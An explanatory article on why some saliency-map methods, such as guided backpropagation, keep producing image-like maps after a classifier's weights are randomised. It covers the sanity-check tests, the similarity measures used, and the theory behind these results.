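# Why some saliency maps survive weight randomisation and others do not

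## What is a saliency map, and what does randomising the weights test?

A saliency map is a picture that marks which parts of an image influenced a neural network's output. If a network classifies a photograph as a junco, a small North American bird, the map might show the bird's head in bright colours and the branch under it in dark ones. Researchers use these maps to debug models, look for bias and meet demands for explanations of automated decisions. They can choose among dozens of procedures, which can explain the same prediction differently. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

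Nobody has a correct saliency map to compare others against. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a check that doesn't need one. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers and computed the map again. Some widely used methods still produced much the same map. Whether a method does this depends on how the classifier computes its output and what the method uses from that computation.

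### The classifier

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one score per class. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the usual design, a convolutional network, which is a stack of layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the output of the layer below. At each position, it multiplies the filter's numbers, called weights, by the values underneath and adds up the products.

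Sliding the two-number filter (−1, 1) along the row of pixels 0, 0, 5, 5 gives 0, 5, 0, where the 5 marks the change from dark to light. The row 5, 5, 0, 0 gives 0, −5, 0. The network then applies the ReLU, a function that passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so the second result becomes 0, 0, 0. Many networks then pool, keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

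The last few layers are fully connected, meaning each unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer below. The final layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

Training sets the weights. Zeiler and Fergus fed their network 1.3 million labelled photographs, compared its output with the labels, and adjusted every weight in the direction that reduced the error. The lower layers, near the input, learned to respond to corners and edges, and the upper layers, near the output, to whole objects such as keyboards and dogs. The designers chose the architecture (the number of layers, the filter sizes and the positions of the ReLUs) before training began, and randomising the weights does not change it.

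### Three ways of scoring pixels

An attribution method scores each part of an input for its influence on the model's output, and a saliency map shows those scores as an image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, while the logit is a single number. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that there are infinitely many ways to divide one number among so many inputs. Every method therefore needs a further assumption about what influence means.

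Gradient-based methods take a derivative: they measure how much the logit moves when a pixel changes very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a model whose score is just a weighted sum of the pixels. There the size of a weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is no weighted sum, but near any given image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

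$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$. One backward pass through the network, as in training, computes all of $w$. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and, for colour images, kept the largest of each pixel's three values. In the related task of generating an image that maximises a class's score, they preferred the logit to the probability because a class's probability also rises when the scores of the other classes fall.

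Several later methods start from the same derivative. SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the image. Gradient × input multiplies it by the pixel values. Integrated Gradients averages it along a path from a baseline image, often plain black, to the real image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Grad-CAM takes the derivative at the last convolutional layer and uses it to weight that layer's outputs, which gives a coarser map. Some surveys, including Sarpong and Commey's, put Grad-CAM and its relatives in a separate group.

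Propagation-based methods also run backward from the output, but with altered rules. The ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU only where the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus's DeconvNet instead passes back only positive signals, whatever the ReLU's input was. Guided backpropagation applies both conditions. Suppose three ReLUs had inputs 2, −1 and 3, and now receive backward signals −4, 5 and 6. The gradient passes back −4, 0 and 6, DeconvNet passes back 0, 5 and 6, and guided backpropagation passes back 0, 0 and 6.

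*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which divides the logit among the pixels. If a unit holds a relevance of 8, and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its value, the basic rule gives them 6 and 2. LRP repeats this layer by layer back to the pixels, and in the basic scheme the shares in every layer add up to the logit. Variants of LRP use different rules to divide a unit's relevance among its inputs. All these methods use the network's weights and the values inside it, but the method's designer chooses the rules for combining them.

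Perturbation-based methods alter the image and record how the output changes, without using the network's internals. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply. The score of a patch is the output for the intact image minus the output with the patch covered. RISE covers the image with many random masks and averages them, giving more weight to those that left the output high. LIME fits a small linear model to the outputs for altered images and uses its coefficients as scores. With any of these methods, the user has to choose which pieces to cover and what to put in their place, and the model doesn't determine either choice.

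### Replacing what the network learned

Adebayo and colleagues argue that a map that does not depend on the weights cannot show what the network learned, because the weights encode what it learned from its training data. They conclude that such a map is no use for finding out why the network makes mistakes.

The linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is a simple example. Its derivative with respect to x₁ is w₁ and with respect to x₂ is w₂, so its gradient map is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂). If training produced the weights (3, −1), the map is (3, −1). If we replace them with random weights, say (−0.5, 2), the map becomes (−0.5, 2).

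By contrast, a method that scores each input by its own size returns (4, 1) for the input (4, 1) with either set of weights. With the trained weights this looks sensible, since x₁ contributes 3 × 4 = 12 to the output and x₂ only −1. With the random weights the contributions are −2 and 2, so the two inputs matter equally, but the map is still (4, 1).

The test can show that a map doesn't depend on the weights, but not that a map is correct. If a map stays the same whatever the weights are, it contains no information about them, although Adebayo and colleagues allow that it may still reflect the architecture. A map that changes can still be wrong, since a method that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator would also produce a new map every time. Most real maps change partly, and later critics dispute how much partial similarity proves.

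The weight randomisation test compares two saliency maps for the same image and class, one computed from the trained network and the other computed after replacing weights with random values. The class has to stay fixed because the randomised network will usually favour a different one. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), for example, keep the original label for every map in *A Note about*. Adebayo and colleagues drew the random values from a truncated normal distribution (with a standard deviation of 0.01 for their small convolutional network) and repeated the test with a uniform one. In Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, they also replaced the biases and the normalisation variables, since training sets those too.

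The test comes in three forms, which differ in the layers they touch:

- Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and works down without restoring anything. In a network of three layers, with layer 3 next to the output, the first step randomises layer 3, the second layers 3 and 2, and the third all of them. For Inception v3 the cascade has 17 steps, one per block of layers.
- Full randomisation is the end of the cascade. One can also go there directly, as *GNN-VIEW* (2026) does for a weather-forecasting network, with five random seeds so that a single odd draw does not settle the matter.
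- Single-layer randomisation replaces layer 3 alone, then layer 2 alone, then layer 1 alone, with trained weights everywhere else.

A cascade shows the depth at which a map begins to change. It is less informative about any one lower layer, because all the layers above are already random when the cascade reaches it. Randomising a single layer on its own tests that layer separately. Reports of a cascade typically give the mean rank correlation with the original map after each step. *FedXCrop* (2026) does this for crop-disease classifiers, averaging over 40 images.

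"Full" randomisation also needs a statement of which layers it covers. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies the check to VGG16, a classifier with sixteen layers of weights, but randomises only the last three. The other thirteen layers keep their trained filters, so this is a much milder test than randomising the whole network.

Adebayo and colleagues paired weight randomisation with a second test, which randomises the data. They shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a new network until it got more than 95 per cent of those labels right. A network can do this only by memorising the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared this network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The first network's weights come from real training, but they encode a meaningless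 link between image and label. Adebayo and colleagues give a medical example. If a method gives the same explanation after somebody assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it did not explain the relation between scan and diagnosis.

### Measuring whether two maps are alike

Both tests compare saliency maps, and Adebayo and colleagues used four measures to do this. Two are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which sorts the pixels of each map by score and correlates their positions in the two lists. The signed version keeps the plus and minus signs, while the absolute version removes them before sorting. Suppose a map has four pixels with scores 4, −3, 2 and −1, and randomisation turns these into −4, 3, −2 and 1. The signed correlation is −1, and the absolute correlation is +1. So the absolute version can stay high even when the evidence for and against a class is completely reversed.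 The signed version can fall sharply while a picture that shows only absolute values barely changes, so it can be a poor guide to what people will see. The two versions coincide for methods whose scores are never negative, such as Grad-CAM.

Sundararajan and Taly found a further trap in the absolute version. In a typical image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, nearly 80 per cent of the pixels are black. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies each score by the pixel's difference from black, so all those pixels score exactly zero whatever the weights. Shared zeros push the correlation up. Let $p$ be the share of pixels that are zero in both maps, and let the remaining scores be positive and wholly unrelated. The zeros tie at the bottom of both rankings, and the gap between them and the rest is common to the two maps. For a large image the correlation works out at

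$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

If two maps share only the positions of their zero pixels, their rank correlation is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80 per cent are. The first figure is in line with the value above 0.8 that Sundararajan and Taly measured on random vectors. To avoid this effect, they correlate only the pixels that differ from the baseline.

Ranks also discard magnitude and position. Dividing every score by a thousand leaves the ranking unchanged. Pictures lose magnitude too, since software usually stretches each map to the full range of colours before displaying it. Shifting a map of thin outlines by one pixel is hardly visible, but it may greatly lower the correlation. A constant map has no ranking to correlate. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) encountered this problem when randomisation left some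 maps almost uniform.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small patches at the same place in two maps A and B and averages over the patches. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give its form for one patch:

$$\frac{k_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\times\frac{k_2 + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{k_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

Here m is a map's mean score in the patch and v is the variance of its scores there, cov(A, B) is the covariance between the maps, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the range of values. The first factor compares brightness and the second compares contrast and structure. If both patches are flat, the second factor is k₂/k₂ = 1, so large blank areas raise the index regardless of how the maps differ on the object. Noise lowers the index, because uncorrelated patches have zero covariance and the second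 factor then shrinks towards zero as their variances grow. Binder and colleagues conclude that a noisy method will get a low SSIM whatever the model does. A low value may therefore mean that the map changed with the weights, or that it was noise both before and after.

HOG similarity compares the edges in two maps. HOG stands for histogram of oriented gradients, where "gradient" means a change of brightness across the map, not the derivative of a logit. The method divides each map into cells (16 by 16 pixels in the 2018 work), tallies the edge directions in each cell, and correlates the two sets of tallies. Unlike rank correlation, it tolerates small shifts. But the usual implementation counts light-to-dark and dark-to-light edges as the same direction, so it treats a map and its photographic negative as identical.

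Adebayo and colleagues checked that the measures do not always give high values. They compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero. This check does not rule out misleadingly high values for two maps that share blank regions or are both smooth. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) gives an example with smooth maps of medical images. It uses a different measure, cosine similarity, which treats each map as a vector and compares their directions. After full randomisation, one smooth map without negative scores still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, although the overlap between their highest-scoring tenths had fallen to 0.109, about the level expected by chance. The measures can also disagree with visual impressions. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that some of the 2018 comparisons registered a clear difference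 between maps that look very similar.

### The edge detector

An edge detector is an old image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in an image. The filter (−1, 1) is a crude example. Practical versions are more elaborate, but they typically involve no training, and their output depends only on the image.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the output of an edge detector with saliency maps for three photographs and the Inception v3 classifier. The edge detector's output looked strikingly similar to the maps from several methods. It also highlighted features that a viewer could easily take for the reasons behind the classification. The outline of a bird consists of edges, and a blurred background has few, so an edge picture of a bird photograph is bright on the bird. A viewer who already knows that the network's output was "junco" can then take the bright area as the reason for it. Adebayo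 and colleagues describe this as a risk of confirmation bias.

People do not normally treat an edge detector as an explanation, because they know it uses no model or training data. It would score 1 on all four measures at every step of the cascade, since no step changes the image. The edge detector is therefore the benchmark for any attribution method whose map hardly changes when the weights are randomised.

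## Which methods keep their maps, and which lose them?

Guided backpropagation behaves much like an edge detector. Its maps stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues gave Inception v3 random weights, whereas those from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed. Most other methods fall in between, depending on the network and the measure of similarity. A larger comparison from 2026 quantifies this.

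### The 2018 experiments

Adebayo and colleagues focused on the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, to get finer detail.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used a version of Inception v3 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 93.9 per cent of the test images. The paper also used two kinds of small network, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on the MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. On the MNIST test digits, the convolutional network was right 99.2 per cent of the time and the fully connected network 98.7 per cent. All these networks had learned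 a great deal that randomising their weights could destroy.

In the cascade, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed along with the weights. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed no change on any network or data set, however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. The Grad-CAM map did change, but the fine outlines in the product come from guided backpropagation.

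Adebayo and colleagues tested guided backpropagation on an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. They made one map of an X-ray with the trained network and a second map of the same X-ray after randomising all of the network's weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist could not have told from the trained network's map whether the network had learned anything about bones.

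In the Integrated Gradients and gradient × input maps, the junco's shape was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had become random, and the absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity all reflected this. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The maps still marked the same pixels, but their signs no longer matched those in the trained network's maps.

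Adebayo and colleagues therefore passed the gradient and Grad-CAM, failed the two guided methods, and described the other cases as a conflict between visual inspection and the rankings. Their curves also show how much a verdict can depend on the measure. Grad-CAM and the two guided methods kept the highest SSIM scores on Inception v3, so a tester who used only SSIM would have failed Grad-CAM too. Its scores may have stayed high because its coarse maps have flat areas. The signed rank correlation curves for Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and the plain gradient coincided on Inception v3, so a tester who used only that measure would have passed all three.

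Randomising one layer at a time gave much the same results. The guided maps remained almost unchanged whichever layer was randomised. The shape of the input also stayed visible in the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the shuffled-label test on the small networks. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially between the network trained on the true labels and the one that had memorised shuffled labels, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly this time, but the shuffled-label network's map of a handwritten 0 still gave positive scores to most of the digit, even though its training labels were unrelated to the images.

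With Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the signs changed most, but the digit still stood out. The effect was particularly strong on MNIST, where the backgrounds are mostly black, and a similar effect appeared on Fashion MNIST. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst who only looked at these maps could mistake them for legitimate explanations. The evidence from shuffled labels is narrower than that from random weights because it comes only from small networks and simple images.

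### Three architectures in 2026

The 2018 paper presents its results mostly as curves and pictures. *Playing the network backward* (Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives numerical averages for about a dozen methods on each of three networks. The paper mainly describes gradient and relevance methods as games played backward through a network. It also compares the backward calculations behind the maps, but the numbers below cover only the maps.

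The images were 565 photographs from 50 classes of ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with the outline of each object marked. The networks differ in design:

- VGG-16 is a plain stack of layers.
- ResNet-50 adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it to a later layer.
- ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. It cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and each patch then draws information from the others through a mechanism called attention.

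Zimmermann and colleagues randomised the convolutional and linear layers cumulatively from the output to the input, and tabulated the similarity of the maps once all these layers had been randomised. They drew the new weights from a normal distribution with a spread suited to each layer's size. For methods with tunable settings, they used 50 other images to choose the settings whose maps best located the object. The results therefore describe each method in one configuration.

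Three of the methods are versions of relevance propagation. LRP-ε adds a small constant to the basic rule's denominator, which damps weak contributions. LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive connections. LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. The version here distributes twice a unit's relevance among the positive contributions and subtracts an amount equal to the unit's relevance across the negative ones.

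LIME and KernelSHAP work on superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels that a segmentation algorithm finds without using the model. Both fit a linear model, but KernelSHAP weights the combinations of covered superpixels so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values, which divide a total among contributors by a rule from game theory.

In the table, "rank" is the absolute rank correlation between the trained and the randomised map, and "HOG" is their HOG similarity.

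| Method | VGG-16 rank | VGG-16 HOG | ResNet-50 rank | ResNet-50 HOG | ViT-B/16 rank | ViT-B/16 HOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.148 | 0.134 | −0.003 | 0.041 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.277 | 0.424 | 0.272 | 0.362 |
| LRP-ε | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.250 | 0.393 | 0.165 | 0.300 |
| LRP-γ | 0.092 | 0.370 | 0.254 | 0.130 | 0.027 | 0.234 |
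| LRP-αβ | 0.299 | 0.535 | 0.217 | 0.344 | 0.454 | 0.469 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.072 | no result | no result |
| LIME | 0.257 | 0.864 | constant | constant | 0.248 | 0.861 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075 | 0.868 | constant | constant | 0.131 | 0.867 |

The gradient and Grad-CAM again kept little of their original maps, which agrees with the 2018 results even though the networks and the way of drawing random weights were different. However, the plain gradient kept a rank correlation of 0.148 on ResNet-50. Integrated Gradients kept more than the plain gradient in every test. Its 0.207 on VGG-16 is compatible with the complete loss of sign found in the 2018 experiments, because these are absolute rank correlations.

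The highest rank correlation in the 2026 comparison is 0.454, for LRP-αβ on ViT-B/16. This is a moderate value, meaning that the pixel ranks in one map account for about a fifth of the variation in the other's. On VGG-16 the highest is 0.341, for LRP-ε. Bias against relevance methods is unlikely to explain these results, because Wojciech Samek, who worked on the comparison, also helped to invent LRP.

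LIME and KernelSHAP have by far the highest HOG similarity, about 0.86 on two of the networks, but their rank correlations are much lower. Both methods score superpixels, which depend only on the image, so the borders stay in the same places even when the scores change.

"Full randomisation" here left some trained parameters unchanged. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 kept their trained normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing between other layers. Adebayo and colleagues had randomised the corresponding variables in Inception v3. ViT-B/16 also kept its position embeddings (which encode where each patch lies), its class token (an extra input that collects information for the classification), and its packed query/key/value projections (which help determine which patches exchange information and what they pass on). These projections hold about 21 million of the standard ViT-B/16's 86 million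 parameters.

The highest rank correlation comes from the partly trained transformer, the network that kept the most of its training. The retained weights cannot be the whole explanation, because the plain gradient fell to −0.003 on the same network. LRP-ε also reached 0.341 on VGG-16, which has no such weights to retain. The gradient's 0.148 on ResNet-50 might come from the shortcuts, the trained normalisation or something else, and the experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

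Zimmermann and colleagues did not include guided backpropagation, so their comparison neither confirms nor challenges the best-known failure of 2018. The value of 0.454 is only the highest among the methods they chose. They also left out SSIM, citing the criticism by Binder and colleagues.

### Negative values and constant maps

The lowest rank correlation in the comparison is −0.502, for Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the last convolutional layer's outputs differently) on ResNet-50. A negative correlation is not an especially clear pass. It means that pixels with high scores in the trained map tended to have low scores in the randomised one.

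Suppose four pixels score 4, 3, 2 and 1 before randomisation and 1, 2, 3 and 4 afterwards. The rank correlation is −1, and reversing the new order recovers the original. Unrelated maps would have a correlation of about zero on average, so −0.502 is further from independence than 0.454. The ranking ignored the signs of the scores, so a negative correlation does not mean that evidence for the class became evidence against it.

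Averaging across images can also hide correlations. If half of the images had a correlation of 0.5 and the other half −0.5, the mean would be zero even though every map was still related to its original. A mean near zero is therefore evidence of independence only if the values for individual images are also close to zero.

After randomisation, ResNet-50's output no longer depended on which superpixels LIME and KernelSHAP covered, so every superpixel got the same score and the map was a single flat colour. Zimmermann and colleagues assigned these constant maps a similarity of zero by convention. The gradient's 0.013 on VGG-16, by contrast, is a measured correlation between two maps whose scores vary across the image.

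A flat map also reasonably describes a network that does not respond to the patches. On VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, where the outputs did vary, the same two methods had a HOG similarity of about 0.86. The zeros are therefore not evidence that LIME's maps are more sensitive to the weights on ResNet-50.

### Close relatives with different results

Maps survive randomisation to varying degrees, and a method's family does not predict how well its maps survive. Integrated Gradients averages ordinary gradients, but on VGG-16 the HOG similarity between its maps before and after randomisation was 0.348, compared with 0.009 for the plain gradient. On ViT-B/16, the rank correlation was 0.027 for LRP-γ and 0.454 for LRP-αβ, although both are relevance rules. On ResNet-50, it was 0.020 for Grad-CAM and 0.266 for LayerCAM, a related method that weights each position of the last convolutional layer separately.

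The order of the methods also changes with the network. LRP-ε kept slightly more of its ranking than LRP-αβ on VGG-16, but much less on ViT-B/16. LRP-γ had a lower rank correlation on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, but a higher HOG similarity. Some of these differences may come from the settings, which Zimmermann and colleagues chose separately for each network.

A method's settings can affect its results a good deal. The 2026 paper includes a modified version of LRP-αβ that concentrates relevance on fewer routes through the network. On VGG-16, the modification lowered the HOG similarity from 0.535 to 0.287 but barely changed the rank correlation, which went from 0.299 to 0.284.

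The result also depends on how many layers are randomised. In the crop-disease classifier of *FedXCrop*, SmoothGrad's rank correlation was 0.746 after the final classifying layer was randomised and 0.808 after the next block down was randomised too. It dropped to 0.321 when the cascade reached the middle blocks and ended at 0.256. Grad-CAM's was already down to 0.392 after the first step and ended at 0.177. Stopping after two steps would have made SmoothGrad seem almost insensitive to the weights. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test and advises caution about the method's apparently good results at locating lesions on leaves.

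*Hidden Monotonicity* randomised only the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that even versions of one relevance method, SplitLRP, differed in how much their maps changed. The map taken from a late layer changed more than those taken from early layers on all three measures in the test.

Two studies disagree about Integrated Gradients. On ViT-B/16, it had a higher rank correlation than any other method except LRP-αβ and its modified version. In *qZACH-ViT*, which tested a model for medical images, it changed the most after full randomisation, with a cosine similarity of 0.628. RISE's cosine similarity stayed close to 1, although its patch rankings agreed less and its highest-scoring patches overlapped less. The studies used different networks, images and measures, so the disagreement can't be attributed to any one of these. Sign changes may explain part of it, because they lower cosine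 similarity but don't affect ranks based on absolute values.

Even on the same network, the images whose maps survive can differ between methods. Zimmermann and colleagues correlated similarity values across the 565 images partway through the cascade. Between the plain gradient and LRP-αβ, the correlations were only −0.10 to 0.30, depending on the network and the measure. Within either method, rank correlation and HOG similarity gave much more consistent results about which images kept their maps, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.82. A few example images chosen because one method's maps changed strikingly on them would therefore be a poor sample for judging another method.

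Surveys often reduce these results to pass or fail. Sarpong and Commey mark Integrated Gradients and gradient × input as passing weight randomisation, citing the 2018 paper, which had put them in neither group. They also mark LRP-ε as passing, citing the same paper, which tested it with cascading randomisation on MNIST digits. In a later test on VGG-16, LRP-ε had the highest rank correlation of all the methods tested. Sarpong and Commey warn that results depend on the implementation, architecture and data set, and they mark the Grad-CAM family as varying between versions. Adebayo and colleagues hoped that their work would lead to more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

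## Why does the plain gradient turn to noise while guided backpropagation redraws the image?

Guided backpropagation makes the same calculation as the plain gradient, except that it also discards negative signals at every ReLU in the backward pass. With random weights, this one change turns a map of noise into a recognisable picture of the input.

Let $u$ be the value that entered a ReLU on the forward pass, and $R$ the signal that reaches it on the backward pass. In these terms, the three backward rules introduced earlier are:

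| Method | Forward input $u$ | Backward signal $R$ | What the ReLU passes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | must be positive | any sign | $R$ if $u>0$, otherwise 0 |
| DeconvNet | any sign | must be positive | $R$ if $R>0$, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | must be positive | must be positive | $R$ if $u>0$ and $R>0$, otherwise 0 |

The condition on $R$ amounts to applying a second ReLU to the backward signal. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, call it the backward ReLU and work out its effect in an untrained network. If these maps showed the network's weights, as people often assume, random weights should produce noise with all three methods.

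### A network of random filters

Their network has one convolutional layer with ReLUs, followed by a fully connected layer that produces the logits. The convolutional layer multiplies every filter $w_i$ by every patch $y_j$ of the image, so the logit of a class is

$$f = \sum_i \sum_j V_{ij}\,\max(w_i \cdot y_j,\,0)$$

Here $V_{ij}$ is the weight connecting the output of filter $i$ at patch $j$ to the logit. All entries of $w$ and $V$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$.

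On the backward pass, the ReLU for filter $i$ at patch $j$ receives the signal $V_{ij}$. The network multiplies whatever gets through by the filter $w_i$ and adds the result to the pixels of patch $j$. Each patch of the map is therefore a sum over filters:

$$\text{gradient: } \sum_i V_{ij}\, w_i\,\mathbf 1(w_i\cdot y_j>0)$$

$$\text{DeconvNet: } \sum_i \max(V_{ij},0)\, w_i$$

$$\text{guided backpropagation: } \sum_i \max(V_{ij},0)\, w_i\,\mathbf 1(w_i\cdot y_j>0)$$

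The symbol $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The complete map is the rescaled sum of these patches, each placed at its position in the image.

Suppose the patch is (0, 1) and there are eight filters, with (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1) each occurring once with V = 1 and once with V = −1. Only (1, 1) and (−1, 1) have a positive product with the patch. The gradient adds each of them once and subtracts it once, which leaves (0, 0). Guided backpropagation adds only the copies with V = 1, so it gets (1, 1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 2), which points in the same direction as the patch. DeconvNet also adds the two filters that have a negative product with the patch, so its total is (0, 0).

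With random weights, the same thing happens on average. V and w are independent, so the mean of each term is the product of two means. For the gradient, one of these is the mean of V, which is zero. The map of any single random network is still not blank, because the positive and negative terms never cancel exactly. Rescaling then makes the remainder visible as noise. (Real gradient maps can contain faint outlines as well, because the image determines which ReLUs are active.)

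For guided backpropagation, neither mean is zero:

$$\mathbb E[\max(V,0)] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad \mathbb E[w\,\mathbf 1(w\cdot y>0)] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

The left-hand result is $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4c, because half of the draws become zero and the positive half averages about 0.8c. For the right-hand result, we rotate the coordinate axes so that one points along the patch y. Whether w · y is positive depends only on the component of w along that axis. The other components are as likely to be negative as positive, so they average to zero. The component along y is normally distributed and counts only when it is positive, so its mean is again $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Multiplying the two results gives $c^2/(2\pi)$ times the direction of the patch.

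For the patch y = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and c = 1, the mean contribution per filter is (0.095, 0.127) for guided backpropagation and (0, 0) for the gradient. Averaging over 256 filters leaves a random error in each entry of about 0.03 for guided backpropagation and 0.04 for the gradient. The guided values are three to four times as large as their error, while the gradient is only error. As more filters are added, both errors shrink, so the guided backpropagation average approaches a scaled copy of the patch and the gradient average approaches zero.

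Guided backpropagation recovers the direction of each patch but not its length. The patch (0.06, 0.08) is ten times darker than (0.6, 0.8) but gives the same mean, (0.095, 0.127). To prove that the map is approximately the input image, Nie and colleagues therefore also have to assume that all patches have the same length. They also ignore the borders of the image.

Real patches differ in length, so scaling them all to length 1 changes the image they add up to. For example, the row of pixels 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 can be split into two-pixel patches that overlap by one pixel. Scaling each patch to length 1 and adding them up gives 0.71, 1.41, 1.02, 1.66, 1.41, 0.71. The two end pixels are low only because each lies in a single patch. Away from the ends, the dark and light areas both come out at 1.41, and the boundary between them appears as a dip (1.02) next to a peak (1.66). The map therefore shows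 the edge but not the difference in brightness, even though none of the filters is an edge detector.

### Why small filters matter

The averages above are accurate only if there are enough filters, and larger filters require more of them. Nie and colleagues show that, for filters with $p$ weights, at most on the order of $p/\epsilon^2$ filters are needed to bring the average within $\epsilon$ of its expected value, ignoring some slowly growing factors. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours has 27 weights, so a few thousand filters are enough for an error of 0.1. A fully connected unit has one weight for every value in the image, so for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels the same formula gives about 15 million units.

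They tested this on a photograph of a tabby cat. The random convolutional network had 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, which moved across the image two pixels at a time, and the random fully connected network had 4,096 hidden units. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat in the convolutional network and noise in the fully connected one. The gradient and DeconvNet produced noise in both.

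Next, they varied the number of filters in the convolutional network and the number of hidden units in the fully connected one. To save computation, they shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels for the fully connected network. Even with 70,000 hidden units, that network produced a worse guided backpropagation map than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

Filter size can't be the whole reason for this result. Each unit in the fully connected network had 12,288 weights, one for each value in the shrunken image, and there were almost six times as many units as weights per unit. The convolutional network had 64 filters of 147 weights each, so it had less than half as many filters as weights per filter. Overlap between patches probably compensates for much of this shortage of filters. Each pixel of the larger image lies in about twelve patches, whose contributions reinforce one another while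 their errors partly cancel. The larger map also has twelve times as many pixels, which makes a shape easier to recognise through noise. Both advantages come from the convolutional design, which randomisation doesn't change, though the second also comes from shrinking only one of the images.

### Why DeconvNet needs max-pooling

DeconvNet has the backward ReLU but does not use the forward input, so it adds up filters whether or not they responded to the patch. Its maps are noise in the simple random network but look like the image in widely used networks such as VGG-16. Nie and colleagues attribute this resemblance to max-pooling.

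On the backward pass, a max-pooling layer sends the signal only to the unit that had the largest output in its neighbourhood. If four ReLUs in a neighbourhood output 0, 0, 3 and 1, the signal goes to the unit with the 3. A unit with a negative input outputs zero, so it can receive the signal only if every unit in the neighbourhood outputs zero. Pooling therefore restores most of the forward condition that DeconvNet leaves out, which makes DeconvNet behave much like guided backpropagation.

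The restoration is imperfect. The unit with the 1 also responded to its patch but receives no signal, and in a neighbourhood of zeros the signal can go to a unit that did not respond. More filters would not remove these errors. Nie and colleagues suggest that these errors cause the texture-like patterns in DeconvNet maps.

When Nie and colleagues inserted a max-pooling layer into the random three-layer network, the DeconvNet map changed from noise to a recognisable cat. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation maps did not change. In a random VGG-16, which is much deeper and includes pooling, the gradient was again noise, while DeconvNet and guided backpropagation reproduced the photograph in fine detail. The results on a random ResNet-50 were similar apart from some grid-like textures, which they tentatively attributed to the network's shortcuts.

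### What the upper layers contribute

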